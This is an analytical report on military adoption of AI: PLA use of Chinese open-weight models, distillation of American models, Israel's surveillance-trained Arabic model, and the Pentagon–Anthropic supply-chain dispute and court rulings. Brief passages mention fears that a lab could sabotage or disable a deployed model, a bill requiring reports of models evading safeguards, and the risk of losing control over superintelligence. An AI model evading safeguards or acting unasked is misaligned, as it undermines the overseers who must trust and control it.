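The PLA often requests commercial language models by name. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, found requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek, among others. In August 2025 one unit wanted a DeepSeek model to translate, answer questions, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another request was for a system that included DeepSeek and would command a group of unmanned vehicles. As far as McFaul and Bresnick know, China's most capable models come from its commercial labs, not its government.

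The PLA's hardware requests also look like those of a customer of AI labs. In May 2025 one of its laboratories asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which American export controls cover, for research using a DeepSeek model with 70 billion weights and an Alibaba Qwen model with 32 billion. At one byte per weight, two H100s could hold both models. Sixteen are enough to run and fine-tune them, but a leading lab uses the equivalent of about a million H100s.

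At first the PLA seems to have strongly preferred DeepSeek. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek's models and only one that mentioned Qwen, according to Taipei Times (2025). The PLA has since sought a wider range of models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes a May 2026 project to write software and build agents, for which DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax's models all had to run on an internal military network without internet access. In July the PLA sought DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records, and DeepSeek for a cyber range, a network on which staff practise attacks.

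All of these are requests, and the congressional investigators who collected the newest ones did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. Such requests are also a small share of procurement notices. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of notices requesting DeepSeek over six months, on a procurement site that posts around 25,000 notices a day.

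The PLA doesn't need DeepSeek's cooperation for any of this. Once a company has published a model's weights, an army can copy them to its own network, and the company can't switch the model off or block uses it objects to. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon couldn't have taken the same form over an open-weight model. Military use of Qwen is also poor evidence that the army directs Alibaba, because organisations can use the model without any role in Alibaba's research. Airbnb, for example, runs customised Qwen models for customer support.

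There is some evidence of closer ties. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee describe the release of open-weight models as a deliberate Chinese strategy that the state backs with policy and capital. They also report that people associated with a PLA cyber-intelligence unit visited the headquarters of Zhipu, another leading lab, several times, most recently in August. The committees have "moderate confidence" that this shows a channel between the unit and Zhipu, but do not say what the visitors discussed. The committees' Republican chairmen want tighter restrictions on Chinese models, so they have a reason to stress such links. Even if they are right that the state funds the release of models, that does not mean it chooses the labs' research.

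### Learning from American models

PLA researchers also use models from labs that refuse to sell to China. They do this through distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one to give it some of the larger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that researchers with military links use the method widely, including with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

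Researchers in one PLA intelligence and cyber unit wanted help with military software but considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write summaries of software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries that could run entirely inside military networks. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defence Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model to fit on a drone, where it could support navigation and targeting without a radio link.

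These papers suggest that the PLA depends on civilian labs in two countries. They don't establish that any of the resulting models went into service, and GPT-3.5 was already far behind the frontier when the unit published its work in 2025. Distillation gives an army a cheaper version of a model that a lab has already built, so an army that relies on it will usually lag behind the frontier.

### Doubts and bad suppliers

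China's system has the usual problems of military procurement, although official policy presents the fusion of the military and civilian sectors as a way to move faster. CSET's researchers say that newer companies still face high barriers and that the state conglomerates remain protected from competition, especially for major weapons.

Private companies won most of the contracts for DeepSeek-based tools that the Jamestown Foundation examined. One of the biggest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a company with 266 employees that supplied computers built around Huawei chips. In February 2026 the PLA banned it from bidding for a year because it had submitted falsified documents, according to *The Private Firms Powering China’s Military AI Push* (2026). Opening the market to small firms brings in new ideas, but the PLA then has to check many suppliers it doesn't know.

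PLA experts also disagree about the models. Supporters like that DeepSeek's models can run on Chinese chips less advanced than Nvidia's best. Experts at an artillery and air defence academy warned that DeepSeek's R1 was too large for small drones, and that its V3 sometimes produced dangerous tactical suggestions, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Other evaluations found that response times were uneven and that tests were too small to support firm conclusions. These complaints resemble what American officers say about ChatGPT and Claude, though they date from 2025 and the models have improved since.

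### Can China adapt quickly without a war?

Ruzic, who used the Lancet drone to argue that constraint makes armies more lethal, thinks China combines Western technological strength with Russian speed. He says China has a large commercial AI industry, established channels for moving its products into the army, a state that sets technical standards for the commercial and military sectors, and steady funding that doesn't depend on a war. He therefore expects the PLA to get sophisticated systems and rapid changes to them.

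The claim about commercial depth fits the procurement records well. The claim about speed is plausible. CSET's finding that the PLA often sets deadlines of three to six months in its requests is better evidence for it than anything Ruzic cites, although it doesn't show that suppliers meet those deadlines.

Ruzic offers much less evidence for his claim that China also integrates lessons from the battlefield. China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, and he doesn't discuss this. He acknowledges that he deduced his account of China from outside indicators, because the institutions are closed to foreigners. Those indicators are mainly doctrine and exercises, such as one in March 2026 in which a swarm of unmanned boats practised patrols and interceptions off Zhuhai. Yet when he criticises Western armies, he says that controlled tests can't reproduce an enemy's countermeasures. The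 same objection applies to the Zhuhai exercise, because the PLA decides what the boats will face.

China could partly make up for this by studying other people's wars. It can watch how Russian and Ukrainian drones fail, and copy the fixes that work. But it can't get reports this way from its own soldiers on how their equipment performs under attack. For now, it seems best to think of the PLA as potentially very quick to adopt new technology but untested at adapting under fire.

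### Israel's model of spoken Arabic

In March 2025 the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military eavesdropping agency, had built a large language model from intercepted Palestinian phone calls and text messages (Davies and Abraham, 2025, *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data*, the Guardian). This is the closest known case of a defence body training its own large general-purpose language tool on data that no company has.

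The project began after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, when the Israeli army set up a team to look for military uses. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* reports that OpenAI refused to give the unit direct access to its model or let it run inside the unit's offline system. Models at the time also handled only the standard Arabic of news and literature, not the dialects people speak. Hardly any transcripts of everyday speech exist online, so a company couldn't easily fix this by collecting more web pages. The unit had millions of recorded conversations, and a security source said even a call asking someone to come outside was "gold" for training.

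One source put the training data at 100 billion words of Arabic. +972 Magazine doesn't give the number of weights or say whether the unit trained a network from scratch or started with an existing one. For comparison, Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If an Arabic word takes two tokens on average, the unit's data come to about 200 billion tokens, which is a little over 1 percent of Meta's and small by the standards of frontier training. It is still a huge collection of spoken Arabic, and could make a model unusually good at understanding Palestinian phone calls, but it contains little that would improve the model's programming or mathematics.

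The unit made little progress at first because it lacked people who knew how to build such models. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, Israel called up reservists who worked at Google, Meta and Microsoft. Employees of AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that develops language models, also took part during their reserve duty. A security source said they brought knowledge that had been available only to "a very exclusive group of companies worldwide". Google said that its employees' reserve duty had no connection to the company.

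The army combined its own data with expertise from industry. Conscription let the state use that expertise without signing a contract or asking Google's management, which few other governments could do on this scale.

Intelligence officers hoped to ask the model questions about individuals, such as whether two people had ever met. Three security sources confirmed that the project existed, and the model was still in training in the second half of 2024. It was unclear whether the army had deployed it. No test results are public, so outsiders can't tell whether it performs better than a commercial model that handles Arabic well. Commercial models have probably become much better at dialects since the unit began the project.

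The army also kept buying from companies, and later used OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off the unit's access to some cloud storage and AI services after the Guardian and its partners revealed that the unit stored intercepted calls in a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces part of the report. The army has a good reason to own a model, even a mediocre one, because one company has refused it and another has cut off some of its services.

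Unit 8200's advantage should last longer than Ukraine's, because a dialect changes slowly and recorded calls stay useful for years. Its lead comes from the data it can collect, including recordings of people whom nobody suspects of a crime, rather than from fast retraining. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch objected to recording such people, and a company could hardly do it legally. According to intelligence sources, smaller language models already in use had considerably increased arrests in the West Bank. The increase doesn't show that the models are accurate, since sources also said that a vague suspicion was often enough to detain someone.

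The CIA has also built a chatbot for public information, and British agencies are developing language models. Recorded Future (2025) reports that a Chinese state-owned defence institute applied in December 2024 for a patent on training a military language model with intercepted communications, reports from human sources, satellite data and other intelligence. The application doesn't establish that the model exists.

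### Europe enters through defence

European companies have no comparable archive of intercepted speech and much less money than the American labs. But their governments are rearming. The European Union's members spent about €381 billion on defence in 2025, nearly twice as much as ten years earlier. Bego cites estimates that venture capital investment in the EU's dual-use (civilian and military) AI grew by around 80 percent between 2024 and 2025.

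The best-known result is Helsing, a German start-up worth more than $1 billion that develops AI for military aircraft and drones. Bego counts it among the new companies now competing with old arms makers such as BAE Systems and Leonardo. Portugal's Tekever, which makes drones, is another. A few years ago many European investors avoided defence technology, and some had rules against investing in it. Thirteen venture funds in Europe now specialise in it, five of them founded in 2025.

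Bego thinks this spending could eventually strengthen European AI in general. A defence ministry can be the large first customer that a start-up often needs. Engineers and investors then gather in cities such as Munich, and some later found civilian companies. Silicon Valley grew partly on military contracts. Israel is a more recent example. Many of its technology workers served in the army, and one index ranked its AI industry seventh in the world, although its economy was 29th.

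This is a reasonable way to build an AI industry, but it is slow to reach the frontier. Defence start-ups in the United States and Europe together raised about $7.7 billion in venture capital in the first ten months of 2025, less than a sixth of what OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026. American investment in defence technology is still about three times that of Europe's NATO members combined. Most European deals are small, and promising companies have often moved abroad to find capital. Bego calls her conclusions speculative.

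European companies' home countries are also not at war, so the companies go to Ukraine to learn from combat there. Ruzic reports that German contractors now send software updates straight to the front in response to combat feedback. Britain's minister for defence readiness wants to cut procurement times from six years to two. European companies are still catching up. Bego cites several reports that Ukrainian drones and AI routinely outperform Western ones.

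### How the cases fit the three views

The commercial-lead view fits China's language models well, because the PLA takes them from DeepSeek and Alibaba and its researchers learn from American ones. It fits the rest of Chinese military AI less well, because state-owned conglomerates still win the largest contracts. The government also steers civilian technology towards the army, which makes China the obvious candidate for the state-direction view. But the public evidence is about what the army buys and how the state encourages companies to sell to it, with very little about officials choosing what DeepSeek or Alibaba researches. Officials also have less need to direct that research when the army can use the companies' open-weight models.

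Israel's experience partly supports the operational-edge view, because Unit 8200 had data that companies couldn't get and used them for a task that companies' models did badly. But the advantage was narrow, and the unit needed the labs' employees to make use of it. The call-up also shows a form of state direction that the view's supporters tend to overlook, in which a government directs researchers for a few months without directing the companies that employ them.

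Europe's position follows from the commercial-lead view, since countries without a leading lab have turned to uses of AI that cost less to develop. Helsing and its competitors could still provide evidence for the operational-edge view if they use experience in Ukraine to make better weapons than larger American companies can. Rising investment can't establish that their weapons are better, because investors are betting on future government orders, which depend on budgets and politics as well as on how the weapons perform.

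## What defence contracts ask of civilian labs

The Pentagon mostly gets frontier models by signing contracts, which a lab can refuse or try to change. By contrast, the Chinese army can download DeepSeek's weights, and Israel called up engineers from Google and Meta as reservists. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. It called this a "commercial-first approach" and wanted the companies to develop agents for many kinds of military work.

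### What the 2025 agreements cover

Most of what outsiders know about the terms of these contracts comes from The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The news site sued the government and obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted.

The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses such as combat, intelligence, logistics and automated decision-making. These prototypes later became the basis for AI tools on the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon added items to the agreements over time but has blacked out their descriptions.

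All four agreements provide for an exchange of information. The companies give the Pentagon access to their best language models, comment on its AI strategy, and brief it on how their models perform and where they expect the technology to go. Google also agreed to brief officials on how adversaries use AI. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies take part in tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations.

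In return, the labs can receive test datasets for military uses, briefings on missions and threats, and the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. Labs with this information know what their next models have to do well and can start building for those plans early, while developers without such an agreement have to guess.

Test datasets and threat briefings are probably more useful to a lab for winning its next contract than for building more general AI. Test datasets are usually much smaller than training datasets, and threat briefings do more to inform a lab's staff than to improve its models. The contracts mention "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for work such as intelligence analysis and cybersecurity, so some lessons could reach the labs' general models, but the published papers don't establish that any have.

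The labs also agreed to forecast the risks of future models, so that new abilities don't surprise the Pentagon. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that such forecasts have so far contained little evidence and tend to stress speculative dangers that suit the companies. She would rather the public relied on independent assessments. The labs see their next models first, so they have relevant knowledge that nobody else has. But a company has a reason to play down faults that might lose it a sale, so the Pentagon needs independent testers as well.

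### Money and bargaining power

The $200 million is a ceiling, and the amount the Pentagon has actually paid does not seem to be public. Even the full amount would be small for these companies. By the end of March 2026, Anthropic was taking in that much revenue about every two and a half days. OpenAI expected to spend as much on compute every day and a half.

The labs therefore need the Pentagon's money much less than the Pentagon needs their models, especially since it has ruled out building a frontier model of its own. That would give them a strong position if they negotiated together. But they compete, and a lab that refuses the Pentagon's terms on its own loses the work to its rivals.

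The government can also do a lab far more damage than cancelling its contract would. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected a full ban on dealing with federal agencies and defence contractors to cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its total revenue in 2026. Anthropic had a reason to make the harm look large, but the government offered no evidence against the estimate. Even a loss of $2 billion would be 20 times the most the two-year agreement could pay per year on average.

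### The two uses Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, under looser terms than the general public's. Anthropic allowed the models to be used for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, for example. The terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

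In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's position in emails to Emil Michael. He didn't think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". A program might combine millions of people's scattered records into a detailed profile of each person, even if collecting each record was legal.

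On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile because they imply that Claude is both dangerous and indispensable.

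Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

Taken literally, Hegseth's order could have cut Anthropic off from its computing power as well as its customers. Anthropic rents nearly all its chips from cloud companies, the largest of which also work for the Pentagon.

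The government gave its detailed reasons only afterwards, in a four-page memo by Michael dated 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic brought two cases on 9 March. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* covers the Washington case, which the company filed directly in an appeals court.

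| | California case | Washington case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Rita Lin | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, three judges |
| Law | A law of 2010 on the Pentagon's national security systems | A law of 2018 on supply-chain security in federal purchasing |
| First decision | 26 March: suspended the government's measures | 8 April: let the designation stand during the case |
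| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on nearly all its claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Finding on motive | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it in public | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Latest position | Ruling in effect | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October; still pending in November |

Lin found that once Claude is on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. Michael had warned in a memo that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. The government stopped pressing that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might one day supply a sabotaged new version. It also conceded that Claude is no riskier than other AI models whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect.

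The government's remaining claim was that Anthropic couldn't be trusted, which it based largely on the company's statements to the press. Lin called this an "empty invocation of national security" and ruled that the measures violated Anthropic's right to free speech. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The appeals court in Washington was more willing to defer to the Pentagon. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision. The court noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. One known case occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a health agency using the ordinary commercial model. According to the California order, Anthropic worked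 with the agency to fix the problem.

The judges disagreed about whether a supply-chain risk has to involve bad intent. The 2018 law covers actions that "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilful control for any reason, so it considered Anthropic's actions regardless of motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as such a risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

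The words "sabotage" and "maliciously" support Henderson's reading, since both describe hostile acts. A practical argument for the majority's reading is that a model that refuses an order during an operation causes the same trouble whatever its maker intended. But under that reading, ordinary licence terms could also become a security risk. CCIA warns of this, though it isn't neutral, since it joined a brief supporting Anthropic.

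At the hearing in May, Katsas also said the model was still unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. These concerns justify caution with any language model, so they are a poor reason to exclude only Anthropic's.

Both rulings stand for now. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, including contractors' work on them, but the government-wide ban is unlawful. The Justice Department had already retreated from Hegseth's claim about "any commercial activity". *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, an update from the law firm Wiley, reports that the Justice Department told the California court that defence contractors could still use Claude for other work. Under the designation at issue in that court,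 they could even use Claude to write software for the Pentagon's national security systems.

Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, argues that the Washington ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects all the court's judges to take up the case. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings in favour of the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and the court could rehear the case without reversing the ruling.

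### Who should set the limits

The government's best argument is that voters can remove the officials who decide how to fight a war, but not the executives of a software company. The majority in Washington made a similar point, writing that the president and the defence secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks".

This argument also has a practical side. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank that supports the administration, stresses the uncertainty created when a crucial supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Lin found no evidence that the company wanted any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Still, an officer facing a swarm of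 drones can't wait for Anthropic to approve an exception. And if every supplier had its own list of forbidden uses, staff would have to remember which model they were using to know what they could ask it to do.

Anthropic's case is strongest on autonomous weapons. The company trained and tested Claude, so it should know better than most customers where the model fails. Amodei told Michael that the limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave" and not from second-guessing how the Pentagon runs its operations. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It is hard to describe the limits as a veto over military operations if the Pentagon could switch suppliers.

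His argument about surveillance is different because it concerns whether the government should be allowed to analyse Americans' data, rather than the technical matter of whether Claude can do so reliably. Democracies normally leave that question to legislators. Anthropic still has a good reason to turn down work it considers wrong, even if the work is legal, but refusing gives it no say over what the Pentagon does with somebody else's model.

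The reliability argument also gets weaker as models improve. If a future Claude made fewer mistakes than a human operator, Anthropic would have to defend its limit on autonomous weapons on moral grounds too.

Both sides' arguments are compatible with ending the contract quietly. Even Thayer accepts that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business". The principle that elected officials should control the armed forces explains why the Pentagon wouldn't accept Anthropic's terms, but not why a defence contractor should have to stop buying Claude for its accounts department.

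### The deals with other labs

OpenAI completed its agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the deal "definitely rushed". The company says the agreement prohibits using its technology to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions.

These limits sound much like the ones that got Anthropic banned. Perhaps OpenAI's wording leaves the Pentagon more freedom, for example by ruling out only what the law already forbids. Amodei, who runs a rival company and so isn't a neutral judge, took this view in a leaked memo to his staff, calling OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". Or the wording may have mattered less than the public quarrel, which is closer to Lin's view. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right, because the government blacked out the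 entire "System Oversight" section of the OpenAI contract.

The papers on Google and xAI that The Intercept obtained have no such section. This doesn't show that those companies accepted weaker limits, because the government had not yet released their contracts for classified networks. Two other documents suggested that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI to make its model refuse military requests less often. OpenAI and the Pentagon said these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract has no such provision. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright.

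Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge who studies AI in war, doubts the labs' stated limits because they had already signed contracts that mention work on "autonomous systems". The phrase is too broad to support much of a conclusion, since it could refer to a weapon that picks its own targets, a supply truck that drives itself, or an agent that patches software.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with a wider group of companies to use their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". PYMNTS's *Pentagon Links With 7 AI Giants After Anthropic Dispute* lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Oracle joined them the same month. The Pentagon said it wanted to avoid "AI vendor lock", or dependence on one supplier.

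The Pentagon has taken longer to remove Claude than it planned. In early March its chief information officer gave staff 180 days, until 1 September, but the move was still unfinished on 10 September, according to Vincent. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's newer Mythos model in April, according to news reports that Lin cites. The California ruling was blocking the ban at the time, but it was still odd for the Pentagon to start using a new model from a company it considered hostile.

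### What a lab has to change

A lab that wants military customers has to offer them a different product. Anthropic's commercial models have safeguards that can detect harmful use and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, software gives each request a risk score but can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores. A lab learns far less from customers whose requests it can't read than from how its ordinary customers use a model.

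Anthropic also couldn't check whether the Pentagon was respecting its two limits. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Claude in the strike on the school in Minab, he said he didn't know. The contract dispute was therefore over promises the company had no technical way to enforce. Such promises give the public little assurance, though they can still matter because military lawyers read contracts and officials may not want to break them.

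Secret work also requires people and buildings that the government has approved. Vetting Anthropic for a Top Secret facility clearance took 18 months. Under its February contract, OpenAI sends engineers to work inside the military, including at the commands that run operations. These engineers can see how soldiers use the model and where it fails, much like the contact with users that Ukrainian drone developers value. What they learn may be less useful for OpenAI's other products, because they can't freely discuss secret work with colleagues who lack a clearance.

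Employees can object, as Google's did in 2018, but they seem to have less influence now. Thirty-eight people who work in the AI industry told the California court that the measures against Anthropic could discourage open debate about the dangers of AI. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, in a personal capacity. Both companies later expanded their work for the Pentagon. OpenAI banned military use of its models until 2024, and Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance in 2025.

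There is less evidence about foreign customers. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic with concerns about the designation, but the court's order doesn't give their nationalities. A European ministry might reasonably worry about a supplier that briefs the Pentagon on its adversaries' AI, or about a government that threatens to override a lab's terms. Other foreign buyers may trust Anthropic more because it resisted that pressure. No public sales figures seem to show which effect is larger.

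### The dependence that remains

Michael's answer to the dispute was to buy from more companies. Toh and Mullins argue that this does not solve the larger problem, that the Pentagon still rents technology it has limited means to inspect or control. They contrast this with the Second World War, when government planners set prices, allocated scarce materials and dictated the terms on which industry produced weapons.

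Taxpayers paid for the development of the Maven Smart System, but Palantir owns it and licenses it back to the military. Replacing Maven would probably take much longer than changing the language model inside it, because Maven holds the data feeds, and staff in every command use it. When the military moved away from Claude, it also relied on Palantir to make the change.

Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its ability to develop, maintain and oversee parts of its AI, starting with the data that models learn from and analyse. They don't propose to stop buying commercial technology, and they accept that the change would be costly and inefficient at first. Their advice seems sound for data and testing, which the armed forces need whichever lab they use. It would help less with the models themselves, because armed forces that own all their data would still need a source of frontier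 models.

Congress is considering a more modest measure. In October 2026 senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, explains that it would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to report:

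- who has access to their models' weights and training
- thefts, sabotage and other security incidents
- cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without being asked

A company would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, and seven days to report a serious flaw or worrying behaviour. It would also have to certify at least every 90 days that its information was still accurate and complete.

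These rules would give the Pentagon some of the knowledge it lacks as a renter. They would also give it facts where the 2025 agreements rely on the labs' forecasts, although the labs would still supply those facts. Gillibrand says the Pentagon is deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails", but the duties Vincent describes fall on the companies and wouldn't restrict how the military uses their models. Whether the bill covers the four 2025 agreements depends on how officials count the $100 million threshold. The agreements would qualify if the $200 million ceiling counts, but perhaps not if only the money paid does.

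## Whether governments could take over frontier development

Because the Pentagon was only a customer, it had to negotiate with Anthropic. A government that directed the research itself could decide what to build, who may see it and how the armed forces use it. Americans have argued about a government-run project since 2024, usually comparing it with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

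### The case for a government project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commission, which advises Congress, defines AGI as AI at least as good as people at every kind of thinking. All 12 members approved the report, and the AGI programme was the first of its ten key recommendations.

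Despite the proposal's name, the commission wanted companies, rather than a government laboratory, to do the research. It asked Congress to fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in US defence purchasing. Suppliers have to fill DX orders before any others, so these companies would get chips ahead of other buyers.

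Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a much fuller case that June in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He thinks a lead of a few months in superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, could decide a war. He doubts that a private company could stop Chinese spies who made stealing such a system their first priority. In his view, protecting it would take strict vetting, constant monitoring of researchers and physical defence of the data centres. He also thinks no chief executive should command what would be the most powerful weapon in existence. He argues that courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have kept nuclear weapons under control, whereas the labs' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested". He adds that competing labs might all ignore warning signs in their hurry, while a single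 project with a clear lead would have time to stop for three months.

Aschenbrenner imagines a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing, or a joint venture of labs, cloud companies and government that the labs join more or less "voluntarily". He doesn't expect the army to employ OpenAI's researchers. Most of his argument is a forecast. He expects the government project to be under way by 2027 or 2028, with the core researchers at a secure site and Congress paying trillions for chips and power.

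By December 2026 the labs had not merged. Companies were spending close to a trillion dollars a year on AI, while Congress had not funded even the Pentagon's AI Arsenal. The NSA's reported request for a pause in cryptography research is closer to what he predicted. His deadline had not yet passed, and he points out that the government was also slow to pursue the atomic bomb. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a $6,000 grant, and the full effort began only in December 1941.

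Security seems the best of his reasons, though it doesn't clearly require a takeover. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which describes what a national project would need, claims that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. If so, moving the same researchers into a government building would bring the spies along, unless vetting caught them. Government control also didn't stop the Manhattan Project from leaking to the Soviet Union.

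Others reject the forecast. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts that AI able to do all mental work may come soon and would be essential to military competition, but disputes that the state must therefore take over the research. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht worries that if officials and executives all treat a government-run Manhattan Project as certain, they may plan for it and so bring it about. Government involvement can range from that extreme to the light touch it has had with computers and the internet.

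### Why a race could backfire

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against a race to build superintelligence. It assumes, as supporters of a race do, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this.

On those assumptions, China would have good reason to attack American data centres before the work was finished. It might use cyber attacks or conventional missiles in the hope of keeping the war small. Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because if Chinese spies can steal the research, the United States gains no lead, and if they can't, China has more reason to use force. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a later paper that builds on theirs, adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

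A country that avoided war would still have to control the AI it had built. To gain an advantage over every other army and AI, it would probably need a very sudden jump in ability, which would leave less time to develop safeguards than slower progress would. If the safeguards worked, the few people in charge of the AI would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over China.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, both get 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back yields 10p points on average and racing yields 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is therefore better whenever p is above one in nine, which requires very little trust in the rival.

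That result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to winning alone. If winning alone were worth 9, each country would hold back only if it thought its rival more likely than not to do the same. If it were worth more than 10, each would race whatever it expected the other to do. An official who trusts American institutions and expects to keep control of the AI may well put the value that high. Katzke and Futerman describe a government that estimates a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China builds it otherwise. They accept that this government would go ahead.

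They would rather have a treaty with inspections, and expect inspectors to be able to tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. This looks doubtful now, because the labs build models for programmers and lawyers with the same chips, staff and methods that a superintelligence project would use. For the same reason, China might fear OpenAI's next model with or without a government project. A project with "Manhattan" in its name would be more provocative because its purpose would be clear, but leaving the work to companies doesn't remove the danger.

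### One project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a paper by the research group Forethought, compares merging the Western labs with leaving several of them in competition. Forethought calls the paper a rough note.

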